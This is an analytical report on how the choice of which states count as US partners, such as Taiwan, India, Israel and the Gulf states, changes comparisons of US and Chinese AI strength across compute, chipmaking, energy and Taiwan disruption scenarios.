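Taiwan, officially the Republic of China, has its own elected government, armed forces and currency. Beijing claims it as part of China. In 1971 the UN General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing, and only about a dozen states now have formal diplomatic relations with Taipei.

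Whether Taiwan is a state depends partly on the definition of a state. The Montevideo Convention of 1933 requires a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to deal with other states. Taiwan has a good claim to meet all four, although it has never formally declared independence from China. Lawyers who hold that a state exists only when others recognise it reach a different answer.

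The United States switched its recognition from Taipei to Beijing in 1979 and ended its defence treaty with Taipei a year later. It acknowledges Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China but has not endorsed it. Under the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, the United States supplies Taiwan with defensive weapons, maintains the capacity to resist the use of force against Taiwan and treats any such use as a matter of grave concern, but it is not obliged to fight. A 2002 law adds that Taiwan should be treated as a major non-NATO ally for arms transfers, without formally making it one.

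An analyst can count Taiwan's chip production without deciding whether Taiwan is a state, because it appears in the data as a separate economy. All three democracy indices rate Taiwan separately from China, and Freedom House lists it as a country but Hong Kong as a territory. However, a rule that counts only treaty allies excludes Taiwan even if the analyst considers it a state.

### How Rhodium scores alignment

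A state's level of democracy is a poor guide to which side it takes. EIU looked for a link between democratic decline and voting with China at the UN General Assembly, but found no statistically significant result when it compared China's votes with those of the Group of 77 developing countries.

Goujon and colleagues measure alignment directly, with a score from −5 (closest to China) to 5 (closest to the United States) that is half political and half economic. They use the score to judge how feasible it would be to bring a country into the American bloc, but not to define the G7+.

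For the political half, each country receives points for its ties with each side, and those for ties with China count as negative.

| Points | Ties with the United States | Ties with China |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Five Eyes (intelligence sharing), AUKUS | None |
| 4 | G7 | Mutual defence treaty |
| 3.5 | NATO | Chinese base or military access, security or policing agreement, or relations China describes as extremely close |
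| 3 | The Quad (with Australia, India and Japan), major non-NATO allies, collective defence arrangements | BRICS, Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) |
| 2.5 | Traditional free trade agreement | Active in the Belt and Road infrastructure programme, BRICS partner |
| 2 | Trade and investment framework agreement | Inactive in Belt and Road, SCO partner or observer |
| 1.5 | Trade and investment framework agreement (listed again) | Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) |
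| 1 | Diplomatic recognition | Diplomatic recognition |
| 0 | US "country of concern" | Recognises Taiwan |

Only the highest entry on each side counts, except that a zero overrides everything else on its side. Australia gets 5 for AUKUS and −1.5 for the AIIB, so its political score is 3.5. India gets 3 for the Quad and −3 for BRICS, so its score is 0.

The economic half compares how much each country depends on the United States and China for exports and imports, and how exposed it is to their export controls. Goujon and colleagues score countries relative to one another. Taiwan scores 5 on trade in goods subject to US controls because it trades the most of them, and Mongolia scores −5 on export dependence because it depends most on exports to China. Goujon and colleagues do not publish the weights they use to combine the measures, so others cannot fully reproduce this half.

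The final score is the simple average of the political and economic scores. India's political score is zero, so its final score is half its economic score, and whether it is positive or negative depends only on trade. Australia would need an economic score below −3.5 to be classed as closer to China.

The score is unsuitable for choosing which states' AI inputs to add together as a bloc, because one of its components, exposure to US controls, includes an index of national AI capacity. A state can therefore count as closer to the United States partly because it is strong in AI. A bloc chosen this way would tend to look strong because its members were selected partly for their strength.

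### Does it make sense to count only the highest membership?

The rule sensibly avoids counting the same relationship more than once. Britain, for example, belongs to Five Eyes, the G7 and NATO, which largely reflect the same relationship. But the rule also ignores how many ties a country has. India belongs to the SCO and the AIIB as well as BRICS. If it left BRICS, its score would still be zero, because SCO membership also earns −3. India's signing of the Pax Silica declaration doesn't affect its score either, because the table has no entry for that grouping.

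Other reasonable rules change India's result. Counting every one of these groups would give India 3 − 3 − 3 − 1.5 = −4.5, while averaging the groups on each side would give it 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. India could therefore lean towards China, lean towards the United States or sit exactly between them on the same facts. Australia stays on the American side under all three rules, scoring 11.5 if its memberships of Five Eyes, AUKUS, the Quad and the AIIB all count and about 2.8 if they are averaged.

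Small inconsistencies in the appendix matter for states with scores near zero. NATO membership is worth 3.5 points in the table but 3 in the text. Hungary signed a security agreement with China in 2024 that allows joint police patrols, which appears to earn −3.5. Its political score would then be 0 using the table's figure or −0.5 using the text's, and the lower score would put a NATO member slightly on China's side.

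### The states by rule

The last column below applies Rhodium's published points to each state's memberships. Except for India's, the figures are not Rhodium's own, and they leave out the economic half. A range means the entry is ambiguous. Saudi Arabia, for example, has not clearly accepted its invitation to join BRICS.

| State | Democracy indices passed | US defence commitment | Political alignment |
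|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | All three | No treaty; arms supplies under US law | 1.5 to 3 |
| Israel | All three | No treaty; major non-NATO ally | 1.5 |
| Hungary | EIU only | NATO treaty | −0.5 to 1 |
| India | EIU only | None | 0 |
| Singapore | EIU only | None | 0 to 0.5 |
| Qatar | None | Executive order; major non-NATO ally | 0.5 to 1 |
| Saudi Arabia | None | No treaty; major non-NATO ally | 0 to 0.5 |
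| UAE | None | None | −1.5 to −1 |

The democratic bloc gains Taiwan and Israel if states must qualify as democracies on at least two indices. A bloc defined by treaty alliance gains only Hungary, and one defined by a political alignment score clearly above zero gains Taiwan, Israel and Qatar. None of these four states passes all three tests.

Of the published groups, the T-12 has the clearest mismatch between its label and its members. Cohen and Fontaine wanted a group of liberal democracies, but V-Dem now classifies only seven of their twelve states that way. It classifies Canada, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States as electoral democracies, and India as an electoral autocracy. If the test is democracy of any kind, only India fails under V-Dem's classification, and no state fails under the EIU's.

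Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a "free world" coalition but do not list its members, so its membership cannot be tested. Their data centre model, however, includes the UAE, which Freedom House rates Not Free, and India, which it rates Partly Free. A coalition that built data centres in those countries could not describe all its host states as free.

Neither Rhodium's G7+ nor Pax Silica is presented as a group of democracies, so an argument about democracies should not label their totals democratic. Of the G7+'s 37 states, only Hungary and Mexico fail on both V-Dem and Freedom House. Seven of the 24 states that had signed the Pax Silica declaration by August 2026 fail on both: El Salvador, India, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE. All 18 partners in the top tier of the AI Diffusion rule pass on both indices, although the Commerce Department did not choose them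 for being democracies.

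## On which measures can the choice of states change who is ahead?

The choice of states can change who leads only if the states in dispute hold more than the gap between the two cores. For a measure that divides up a world total, this test becomes simpler. Let the leading core hold *A* per cent of the total and its rival *B* per cent, and suppose that every other state joins the rival. The difference between the sides is then:

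*A* − *B* − (100 − *A* − *B*) = 2*A* − 100

A state with more than half of the world total stays ahead no matter how an analyst assigns the other states, while a state with less than half could fall behind. The rival's own share does not affect this test. The calculations below treat only the United States and China as cores, so Japan, Germany, India and the Gulf monarchies all count among the other states.

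### The US lead in compute survives any list

Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to the AI Chip Imports explorer that Epoch AI released in October 2026. These figures for located compute rest mainly on customs records, which are informative because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the data). Leaving out chips from before 2022 makes little difference because supply has grown fast since then. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a roughly sixfold rise in 2023.

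All other states together hold the remaining 18%. The table compares this result with two other measures from Epoch AI. The shares come from Epoch AI, but the last three columns do not; they show how many units of compute the American side has for each unit on China's side.

| Measure | US | China | All others | US and China alone | Others added to US | Others added to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
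| Located compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 18% | 7.2 | 9.0 | 2.6 |
| Known AI clusters, May 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% | 5.0 | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| Owned compute, end of 2025 | 71% | 5% | 24% | 14 | 19 | 2.4 |

The United States holds well over half of the total on every measure, so no choice of partners can change who is ahead. Even if Japan, Germany, India, the Gulf states and every other country were counted with China, the United States would have at least 2.4 times as much compute as that whole group.

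The American share in the last row is a minimum, because it covers only Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Other American owners, such as the cloud company CoreWeave, are in the "all others" column. The Chinese share is slightly above 5%, so the ratios of 14 and 19 are a little too high.

The size of the American lead in compute depends more on how compute is defined than on whether states such as Singapore count as partners. The ratio of US to Chinese compute ranges from 5 to 14 depending on the definition. Adding every other state to the American side raises the ratio by at most about a third.

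Some of that spread comes from gaps in the data. Epoch AI's figures for May 2025 cover only the clusters it could identify, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese part of such data as a lower bound because China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's ownership figures leave out smuggled chips and compute rented abroad.

Missing compute would matter for the test only if there were a very large amount of it. For the American share of located compute to fall from 72% to 50%, the records would have to omit compute outside the United States equal to 44% of everything they include, which is more than four times China's recorded total. By comparison, Epoch AI's highest estimate of smuggling through 2025 is 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 8% of the world's stock.

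Counting chips instead of computing power raises China's share of the world total from about 10% to about 18%, 何 reports. The average chip in China is therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. If chips in the remaining countries are as powerful as American ones, the United States would still have about 66% of the world's chips.

The lead is also growing. According to the same report, the United States acquired 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026. That left 22% for China and all possible partners combined, compared with the 28% they have had since 2022.

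### How the eight layers are scored

Compute is one of the measures most favourable to the United States. Goujon and colleagues built a broader index, scoring the United States, its G7+ partners and China from 0 (dependent) to 4 (dominant) in each of eight layers.

For most scores, Goujon and colleagues start with a share of world production and multiply it by four. Companies in the G7+ supply 83% of the machines that etch circuits into silicon, for example, so the bloc scores 3.3 for those machines. Each sublayer's score is the average of its products' scores, and each layer's score is the average of its sublayers' scores. The G7+ averages 3.5 across ten kinds of chipmaking equipment. It scores 3.7 for materials, 2.0 for mature chips, 3.6 for leading-edge chips and 3.1 for memory, so its semiconductor score is 3.2.

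Every product in a sublayer counts equally. Wafer probers, which test chips before they are cut from the wafer, have the same weight as lithography machines, although a shortage of lithography machines would do far more damage.

The index also mixes two ways of assigning production to states. Goujon and colleagues assign it to the state where it takes place if they can, and otherwise to the state where the company has its headquarters. Liu and Turobov keep the two apart and point out that neither a headquarters nor a factory by itself establishes government control.

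If a score is four times a share, the rest of the world's score is 4 minus the scores of the G7+ and China. The fifth column below gives that remainder, and the sixth applies the rule about holding more than half, which means a score above 2.0. Neither column is part of the published index.

| Layer | US | Other G7+ | China | Rest of world | Could some list change the leader? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
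| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.7 | No, China leads |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.1 | Yes |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | No, US leads |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 | – | Scores are not shares |
| Connectivity infrastructure | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.0 | Yes |
| Connected devices | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 0.2 | No, China leads |
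| Digital applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | No, US leads |

### Four layers where the list makes no difference

China's lead is safest in raw materials, a layer that covers rare earths and battery materials. The G7+ scores 0.3, and adding every other state except China would raise that to only 1.0, a third of China's score. China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, so adding mining countries to the G7+ would not change who leads, at least until those countries build refineries. New rare earth mines outside China take about eight years on average to develop.

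In connected devices, which include phones, computers, drones, robots and electric vehicles, the G7+ and the rest of the world together average 1.4 against China's 2.6. The one exception is industrial robots, where the G7+ leads by 2.5 to 1.3.

The United States leads in cloud infrastructure and digital applications even without its partners. Partners add nothing to the cloud score because Goujon and colleagues count data centres by the company that builds them, and the largest cloud companies are American or Chinese. If they had counted by location, partners would score above zero, but the cluster data suggest that the United States would still hold more than half.

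China's cloud score of 0.9 implies a share of about 22%, four times Epoch AI's estimate of Chinese ownership. The score is also hard to reconcile with Goujon and colleagues' own finding that American AI companies spent ten times as much as Chinese ones on data centres in 2025. They used figures for capacity as well as spending but don't publish the breakdown, so the score is more reliable for showing who leads than by how much.

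### Partners give the bloc its lead in connectivity

Connectivity infrastructure covers the radio equipment in mobile networks, the equipment that carries traffic between them, and undersea cables. China leads the United States alone by 1.7 to 0.5. With its G7+ partners, the United States leads China by 2.3 to 1.7, the clearest lead change in the index. Adding India, Singapore and the Gulf states makes no difference, because the G7+ and China together account for the whole market.

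The bloc leads China by 0.6, and its partners contribute 1.8, so leaving out partners that account for more than a third of that contribution would put China ahead. This is the only layer where the published scores favour the bloc but leaving out partners gives China the lead.

However, the published scores for this layer aren't the simple averages that Goujon and colleagues describe in their appendix. The G7+ scores 2.0 for radio equipment, 3.5 for undersea cables and 2.4 for transport equipment, which average 2.6, but its published layer score is 2.3. China's scores of 2.0, 0.4 and 1.5 average 1.3, but its published layer score is 1.7. Extra weight on radio equipment may explain the difference, since it would pull both layer scores towards 2.0. In the other layers with published sublayers, the averages match apart from rounding. The G7+ leads either way, by 0.6 on the published scores and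 by 1.3 on the simple averages.

Semiconductors also pass the test for a possible lead change, but leaving out partners would not by itself put China ahead. The United States alone scores 0.7, close to China's 0.6, while the G7+ scores 3.2. Partners provide nearly four-fifths of the bloc's score, and the average understates how much depends on single suppliers, especially Taiwan for leading-edge chips.

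Including partners changes who is ahead both in the number of layers led and in the total score. China leads in five layers and the United States alone in three, but the G7+ leads in four and China in three, with AI models tied. China's scores add up to 13.9 points, compared with 10.5 for the United States and 17.2 for the G7+. Goujon and colleagues rightly don't add up the layers, because a point in drones is not worth the same as a point in leading-edge chips. But the reversal supports their argument that the United States needs partners to match China across a wide range of industries.

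### Why the tie in AI models is misleading

In AI models, adding partners appears to turn a narrow Chinese lead of 2.7 to 2.5 into a 2.7 to 2.7 tie. But the G7+ and Chinese scores add up to 5.4, and they could add up to at most 4 if each were four times a share of one total.

The score combines two measures. The first is the share of open-weight model downloads on the hosting platform Hugging Face. Anyone can download and run these models. Chinese developers had 41% of the downloads in 2025, and American developers had 31%. The second measure is performance on capability tests. Download shares add up to 100%, so a larger share for one country leaves less for the others, whereas a Chinese model's high test score doesn't lower an American model's score.

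China's 41% share of downloads is worth 1.6 points. If downloads and capability count equally, as stated in the method, China's capability score must be about 3.8 to give an average of 2.7. Both sides can score close to 4 on capability, so their combined total can be well above 4.

Adding states together makes little sense for capability, because a bloc is represented by its best model, and a country with a weaker model doesn't improve it. The United States leads on this measure without partners, because every model that has advanced the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 was American. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 set the latest record in November 2026 with a score of 174, passing GPT-6 Astra's 169. The choice of states can therefore change who is ahead on capability only if it leaves out the United States.

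Downloads are easier to add up, but including more states doesn't clearly change who is ahead there either. The G7+ would need more than 10 percentage points from members other than the United States to overtake China. Developers outside the United States and China account for 28% of downloads, but the largest groups among them are unaffiliated developers and international online communities, which can't be attributed to any state. The tie in the table therefore comes from averaging an American lead in capability with a Chinese lead in downloads, and is little evidence of what partners contribute.

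### Electricity for AI could go either way

Energy is the layer where states outside both blocs matter most. Goujon and colleagues estimate how much electricity each country could supply to AI data centres in 2030 at no more than $80 per megawatt-hour, after meeting expected growth in other demand. Their estimate includes power plants built on site and allows for shortages of equipment such as transformers and gas turbines. They estimate that China could supply 280 gigawatts (GW), largely because it has many coal plants that run less than half the time.

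According to the paper's summary table, China will have more electricity for AI than the entire G7+. According to the energy chapter, it will have more than double the American amount and more than "the rest of the G7+ bloc combined". The chapter's claim is weaker because "the rest" excludes the United States. China scores 1.6 and the whole G7+ scores 1.3, which supports the table's stronger claim.

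The appendix gives no sublayers or calculation for the energy score, so treating it as a simple share is an assumption. This assumption fits the other published figures. Under it, the scores mean that China has about 2.7 times as much available electricity as the United States, which agrees with "more than double".

On that assumption, China has 40% of the world's available supply, the G7+ has about a third, and all other states have the remaining quarter or so. Because China has less than half, the choice of states can change who is ahead. The table converts the scores into gigawatts. Only China's two figures come from Goujon and colleagues, and the others could be off by a tenth or more because the scores are rounded.

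| | Score | Available supply in 2030 | Supply adjusted for chip efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1.6 | 280 GW | About 110 GW |
| United States | 0.6 | About 105 GW | About 105 GW |
| Other G7+ | 0.7 | About 120 GW | About 120 GW |
| All other states | 1.1 | About 190 GW | About 190 GW with US chips, 75 GW with Chinese chips |

Before any adjustment, the G7+ trails China by about 50 GW. It would catch up by adding states that hold a little over a quarter of the remaining 190 GW. If it added all the remaining states, it would have about 420 GW, about 50% more than China.

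Goujon and colleagues' chart divides that remainder among Southeast Asia, India, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and other states. It gives no figure for any of them, but announced projects give some idea of the scale. Companies have announced nearly 20 GW of AI data centres in India since 2025. Epoch AI's list of planned clusters includes a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, a 1.5 GW site at Neom in Saudi Arabia and a 1 GW site in the Indian state of Gujarat. ORF Middle East's *Building AI into the Energy Future* also lists Brazil and Kenya among the countries with gigawatt-scale projects.

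The Indian total and the two Gulf sites come to about 26 GW, half of what the bloc needs to draw level. But a country's announced projects may use only a small part of its available electricity. The consultancy Rystad Energy expects China's data centre capacity to grow from 32 GW to about 60 GW by 2030 on current announcements (Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues, *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*). That 60 GW is about a fifth of the 280 GW in the table. India and the Gulf could therefore put the bloc ahead, but the published figures aren't enough to tell whether they would.

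### Less efficient chips change the result again

A gigawatt powers less computing in a Chinese data centre than in an American one. Huawei's CloudMatrix system, built with its Ascend 910C chips, uses 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 to deliver the same computing power. If that ratio holds until 2030, China's 280 GW will provide only as much computing power as about 110 GW of data centres with Nvidia's chips.

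After the adjustment, China and the United States are almost level, and rounding alone could put either ahead. The G7+ has about twice as much as China even without India or the Gulf states, whereas before the adjustment it needs new members to take the lead.

The bloc would be ahead of China as long as Chinese chips used at least about 25% more energy than American ones for the same work, so its lead doesn't depend on the exact efficiency figure. China would be ahead, as it is before adjusting for efficiency, only if Huawei almost closed the gap.

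If the remaining states sided with China, who led would depend on whose chips those states used. Goujon and colleagues assume that every country except China runs the best American hardware. If all the remaining states joined China's side and kept that hardware, the Chinese side would have about 300 GW against the G7+'s 230 GW. If they switched to Chinese chips, their supply would be equivalent to only 75 GW, and the Chinese side would have less than 190 GW. Adding states can therefore put China ahead only if some of them keep using American chips, which the US government could refuse to sell them.

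These comparisons cover electricity that countries could use, whether or not they will have the chips to use it. Spare electricity helps China only to the extent that it can make or buy those chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory.

### Broader measures of power supply

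A forecast of all data centre capacity, including data centres that don't run AI, shows an even closer race. The consultancy GlobalData expects China's share to rise from 27% in 2024 to 35% in 2030 and the American share to fall from 42% to 34%, according to Sustainability Online's *Electricity consumption from data centres set to triple*. The rest of the world has the other 31% in both years.

Only one percentage point separates the United States and China, so adding almost any sizeable partner would put the American side ahead. Japan and South Korea together use about 5% of the world's data centre electricity and should keep that share until 2030, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy supply for AI*. Both are on every complete list of American partners, so the change in who leads on this measure doesn't depend on any disputed state.

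The American side would find it harder to lead in total electricity. China used 10,573 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, the United States 4,536 TWh and the world 31,779 TWh, according to Switchgear Magazine's report on the think-tank Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026*. China's share is a third, so a large enough coalition could overtake it. But adding the EU and India to the United States would not be enough. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new*, using data from the Energy Institute, says that China generates more electricity than all three combined.

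National electricity generation is a poor measure of AI strength, though, because data centres use only about 2% of the world's electricity. China's lead mostly reflects the electricity used by its factories and homes. AI strength depends on how much power a country can spare, how soon it can connect new data centres, and which chips it can put in them.

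## How much of the democratic lead depends on Taiwan?

If TSMC makes a chip in Taiwan and Microsoft installs it in Virginia, the chip counts as American whether compute is counted by location or by owner. It counts as Taiwanese only when chips are counted by where they are made. Taiwan therefore hardly affects the comparisons of compute in the previous section, but comparisons of chip production depend on it more than on any other swing state.

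Taiwan's own data centres are part of the 18% of recent compute that Epoch AI places outside the United States and China. Adding the whole 18% to China's share would still leave the United States far ahead.

### Taiwan's share of production

American companies design most AI chips but depend on TSMC for two of the three components that Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* covers. TSMC makes the logic dies, which do the calculations, on its 3- to 5-nanometre processes. It then joins them to stacks of high-bandwidth memory with a packaging technique called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). South Korean firms supply about 85% of the memory, which is the third component.

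TSMC makes most of the dies in Taiwan, and nearly all the packaging happens there too. As of January 2026, Taiwan supplied 94% of US imports of graphics processing units, the most common type of AI chip, according to the American economics consultancy Chmura.

TSMC is adding capacity abroad. It already makes leading-edge chips in Arizona, and it said in 2025 that Arizona would have about 30% of its capacity at 2 nanometres and below once all its planned plants were finished. But until packaging moves as well, most wafers made in Arizona have to be shipped across the Pacific to be packaged into AI chips.

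Published figures for Taiwan's share of the most advanced chipmaking capacity differ widely. ITIF (2025) gives Taiwan 92% of world capacity for the most complex logic chips, and gives the United States 0% in 2022. The Federal Reserve gives Taiwan 52% of capacity at 5 nanometres and below in the third quarter of 2023, South Korea 18%, the United States 15% and China none. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap, since the American share is unlikely to have risen from zero to 15% in about a year. The 52% figure is too low for AI, because it is a share of a total that includes all Korean and American capacity, and TSMC makes nearly all AI chips.

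### Three cases for Taiwan's factories

By Goujon and colleagues' figures, the G7+ has about 91% of the world's capacity to make chips at 7 nanometres and below, and China has about 7%. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's capacity below 7 nanometres alone is more than 11 times what Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, have at 7 nanometres. If Huawei and SMIC account for all of China's 7%, TSMC has at least 77% of the world total and the rest of the bloc has at most about 14%.

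The 77% is inferred from the published ratio, and the table treats all of that capacity as if it were in Taiwan. Each share is a percentage of the capacity still working in that case.

| What happens to Taiwan's factories | G7+ | China | Others | World capacity (today = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They keep working inside the bloc | 91% | 7% | 2% | 100 |
| Everyone loses their output | 61% | 30% | 9% | 23 |
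| China takes them over and runs them | 14% | 84% | 2% | 100 |

Counting Taiwan as part of the bloc gives the G7+ a lead of 13 to 1. This assumes that TSMC keeps selling to American designers and that export controls keep preventing it from making advanced AI chips for Chinese designers.

If everyone loses Taiwan's output, the bloc's lead shrinks to 2 to 1, even though China gains no factories. The figures hold only if all other factories carry on as before, which is optimistic for South Korea and Japan if a war closes the shipping lanes. Taiwan's output could also halt without a war. Rhodium Group notes in an analysis of a conflict over Taiwan that a blockade could cause severe disruption without any fighting, and Chmura points to looming shortages of energy and helium on the island.

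If China takes over Taiwan's factories and keeps them running, the bloc's lead of 84 percentage points becomes a deficit of 70. The bloc loses the capacity and China gains it, so the lead reverses if Taiwan holds more than 42% of world capacity, as it does on every estimate above, including the Federal Reserve's. If the bloc loses the factories but China does not gain them, the lead reverses only if Taiwan's share exceeds 84%, which would leave Samsung, Intel and the bloc's other producers with less capacity combined than China has.

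TSMC's capacity outside Taiwan would limit the democratic bloc's losses. If a tenth of the company's capacity is abroad, the bloc would lead China by about 3 to 1 after losing Taiwan's output and trail by about 3.5 to 1 after a Chinese takeover.

### New AI chips would suffer more than wafers

Without TSMC's packaging lines in Taiwan, a 2 to 1 lead in wafer capacity would not give the bloc a lead in new AI chips. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon need all three components, so their output would fall close to zero until someone built enough replacement lines.

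Chinese production would continue. Goujon and colleagues estimate that China can make enough logic dies for about 1.2 million Huawei Ascend chips in 2027 under their most pessimistic assumptions, and more than 6 million under their most favourable. Nvidia shipped 6 million Blackwell chips, which are more powerful than Ascend chips, in the four quarters to the third quarter of 2025. A lack of high-bandwidth memory would probably keep Huawei well below the higher estimate. Even so, China could be ahead in the production of new AI chips while the bloc was still ahead in leading-edge capacity.

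The American lead in installed compute would last much longer. At recent growth rates, one year's additions make up about 60% of all the AI compute ever installed. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's annual output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, so it equals less than 2.5% of the world's stock. The American share of that stock is 62 percentage points larger than China's. If Huawei's output stayed flat, China would need about 25 years to catch up, far longer than the chips will remain useful. The American lead would therefore fade mainly because American chips aged without being replaced.

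Growth would stop much sooner. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, AI companies already want to expand their compute faster than supply chains allow, and chip manufacturing is becoming the main limit.

### Could China run the captured factories?

TSMC's factories are unlikely to sustain full output under Chinese control. Foreign suppliers still have about three-quarters of China's market for chipmaking equipment. Goujon and colleagues warn that without servicing and spare parts from firms such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, the tools already in Chinese factories would degrade and eventually fail. TSMC's factories would be even harder to maintain because they use ASML's EUV machines, which the Dutch government has never let ASML ship to China. Naura, the strongest Chinese toolmaker, makes equipment for nearly every chipmaking step except lithography, the step EUV machines perform.

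Logic dies from a captured factory would also need high-bandwidth memory, and US export controls ban its sale to China. CXMT, China's main producer of conventional memory, planned to start mass-producing an older generation of high-bandwidth memory in 2026, but Goujon and colleagues considered its plans unproven.

But China could overtake the rest of the bloc without running the captured fabs at full output. It would start with 7% of today's world capacity against the bloc's 14%, so it would draw level by keeping only 9% of the captured capacity running. That threshold rises to 21% if a tenth of TSMC's capacity is abroad, or to 62% if Taiwan's share is 52% instead of 77%. Dismissing the takeover case because the fabs depend on foreign servicing therefore requires an estimate of how far and how quickly output would fall.

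The estimate would also depend on what other governments did. Congress is still considering the MATCH Act, a bill that would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from servicing export-controlled tools in Chinese factories. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes American technology controls as caught between deal-making with Beijing and stricter enforcement, and predicts a middle course. An invasion would presumably harden attitudes toward China, but China could respond to a cut-off by withholding minerals that the toolmakers need.

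*The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) raises the possibility that a Dutch lithography machine could do more than aircraft carriers or nuclear weapons to deter the next war over Taiwan. This would work only if Beijing expected a cut-off and cared about it. A government that wanted the island for other reasons might accept idle factories, since the loss of Taiwan's output would still cut the democratic bloc's lead from 13:1 to 2:1. Deterrence would then depend on what China itself stood to lose.

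### Who would lose more from a chip shock?

China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States, according to a study Daniel Carey published for Epoch AI in October 2026. Carey traces chips through input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other.

The method also counts chips inside other goods. Suppose a factory buys $20 of chips and $50 of circuit boards, and the boards contain $10 of chips. The factory's direct exposure is $20 and its total exposure is $30. An analyst repeats this step for the suppliers' suppliers, and so on. If a matrix *A* lists what each industry buys per dollar of its own output, the total requirements are the sum *I* + *A* + *A*² + …, which equals (*I* − *A*)⁻¹, where *I* is the identity matrix.

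Ordinary trade figures miss these indirect purchases. *How does semiconductor trade work*, from the American Enterprise Institute, estimates that about $50 billion of net US chip imports arrive inside other products, compared with $40 billion imported as chips. In *Hidden Exposure*, Baldwin, Freeman and Theodorakopoulos (2023) found that US reliance on foreign suppliers, especially Chinese ones, is much larger than trade data suggest. Counting the chips inside other products should therefore raise the American figure, but China still comes out as more exposed.

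Carey uses the tables to model both a shock to Taiwan and economic decoupling. The ratio of 2.7 measures exposure to chip supply shocks in general, so it is not a forecast of what each country would lose if Taiwan's factories stopped.

A separate estimate, published by Insurance Journal (2026), is that a war over Taiwan, including the damage to shipping, would reduce GDP by 11% in China and 6.6% in the United States in the first year.

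Including America's partners narrows the gap further. The same estimate puts the fall in GDP at 23% in South Korea, 14.7% in Japan, 10.9% in the European Union and 6.1% in the United Kingdom. The average loss for these four and the United States, weighted by the approximate size of each economy, is about 9%. China's loss is therefore only about 1.2 times the bloc's, even before counting Taiwan, whose economy the war would devastate. South Korea and Japan, both essential to chip production, would lose proportionally more than China.

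The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* argues that Washington should use its dependence on Taiwan to make a business case for stability, including to Beijing. The GDP figures support that case because every large economy would lose heavily from a disruption. They are weaker evidence that the bloc could outlast China if the disruption were long.

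Input-output tables also have weaknesses that matter for AI. Haramboure, Guilhoto and colleagues (2022), who separated chips from the wider electronics industry in OECD tables, list two: the level of aggregation and dependence on machinery. A table with a single chip industry cannot distinguish an AI processor from the controller in a washing machine. A chipmaker's purchase of a lithography machine is an investment, whereas the tables trace current inputs, so a calculation based on those inputs alone would miss the dependence on ASML.

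The standard calculation also assumes that industries keep buying inputs in fixed proportions, so it leaves out stockpiles and substitutes. The tables it uses can also be old. The Columbian's *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan* reports an estimate that Bloomberg Economics made using OECD data for 2018, before the boom in AI data centres.

Above all, a country's exposure to Taiwan across its whole economy differs from its exposure in AI. China assembles a large share of the world's phones and computers, which probably raises its figure for the whole economy. But most of the world's new AI compute goes to the United States, and that compute depends on chip packaging in Taiwan. American AI developers would therefore probably lose more from a halt there than Chinese ones, even if the Chinese economy as a whole would suffer more.

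### Why removing one state at a time misleads

Removing Taiwan would stop chip production, but so would removing some other states. *AI Supply Chains*, from the Japanese research institute RIETI, notes that no region has a complete chip supply chain. Maremonti's *Stress-Testing EU-Taiwan Semiconductor Supply Chains* finds that Europe leads in equipment and Taiwan in advanced manufacturing, so each depends on the other.

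Suppose that AI chips require Dutch lithography, Taiwanese fabrication and Korean memory, and that no other state can supply any of them. A leave-one-out test recomputes output with one state removed, for each state in turn. Without the Netherlands, output falls from 100 to zero. It also falls to zero without Taiwan, and again without South Korea. Each state appears to be responsible for 100% of the output, so the three effects add up to 300%. (In practice, factories could go on using installed Dutch machines for a while, so the Dutch effect would take longer to appear.)

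The whole democratic lead in AI chips depends on Taiwan, and it also depends on the Netherlands. It is therefore a mistake to add these effects together, or to treat either one as that state's share of the lead.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the credit so that it adds up to 100%. Imagine that the states join the bloc one at a time, and credit each state with the output that its arrival adds. Then average its credit over every possible order of joining. With three states there are six orders:

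| Order of joining | Output before the last state joins | Who gets the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea | 0 | South Korea |
| Taiwan, Netherlands, South Korea | 0 | South Korea |
| Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan | 0 | Taiwan |
| South Korea, Netherlands, Taiwan | 0 | Taiwan |
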